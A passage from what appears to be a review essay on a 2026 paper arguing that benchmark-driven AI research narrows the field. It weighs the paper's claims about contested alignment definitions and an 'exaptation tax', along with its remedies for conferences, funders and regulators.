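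*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., 2026) raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that tests of ability had a ground truth that didn't depend on the tester, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. But whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe depends on standards that people have to work out together and still dispute. Researchers have proposed several conflicting definitions of alignment, and some reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. A popular benchmark may therefore speed up progress towards whichever definition happened to catch on first.

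This is a good argument against a single score for alignment, but a weaker one against narrower tests. People may disagree about what the mushroom society's agent should be allowed to do, but once they have decided, whether it changed a forbidden file is a matter of fact, just like whether a photograph contains a bird. The argument also depends on a sharper contrast with older tests than there really is, since nobody had a settled definition of a good translation or of intelligence either.

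The other half of their case concerns ideas that become valuable for a purpose nobody foresaw. Biologists call it exaptation when a trait takes on a new function, as when jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the ear. Similarly, graphics chips were designed for drawing images but later made it practical to train large neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues argue that an idea has to survive until somebody needs it, and that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by depriving low-scoring ideas of money, publications and researchers.

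The examples Lotfi and colleagues give can't show how large this tax is, because all of these ideas survived. One is even evidence against it. A leading conference accepted the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing images, though the paper didn't claim better results than its rivals. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove useful. They also cite evidence that AI research has become narrower, though they accept that the cost of computing and the dominance of industry contributed.

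They don't want to abolish benchmarks, and some of their remedies are more promising than others. One is for conferences to rank papers separately by several criteria, such as originality and benchmark results, and accept the best from each list. A lottery would decide between papers that are nearly equal. This would take little effort and produce useful evidence, because researchers could later compare similar papers that won and lost.

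They also want funders and conferences to temporarily protect exploratory work that scores badly, and later check what came of it. The time limit is hard to set, as their own example of the LSTM shows. Researchers published this kind of neural network in 1997, and it attracted little attention for about a decade before it powered voice assistants. A five-year grant would have ended too early, but a much longer one would also support many bad ideas. Work on alignment may justify that expense if existing methods are as inadequate as Lotfi and colleagues fear.

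Their proposal to reward research on evaluation itself has the best support. Outsiders found many of the flaws in earlier benchmarks by testing simple baselines, even though they often had less to gain from this than from setting a record. Lotfi and colleagues add that governments are starting to write benchmarks into regulation, where mistakes are much harder to correct. If a law required a certain score on a named test, companies would keep training for that test long after its designer had retired it. Legislators could instead specify the property they want, such as a model staying within its permissions, and let a regulator replace the test when it stops measuring that property.
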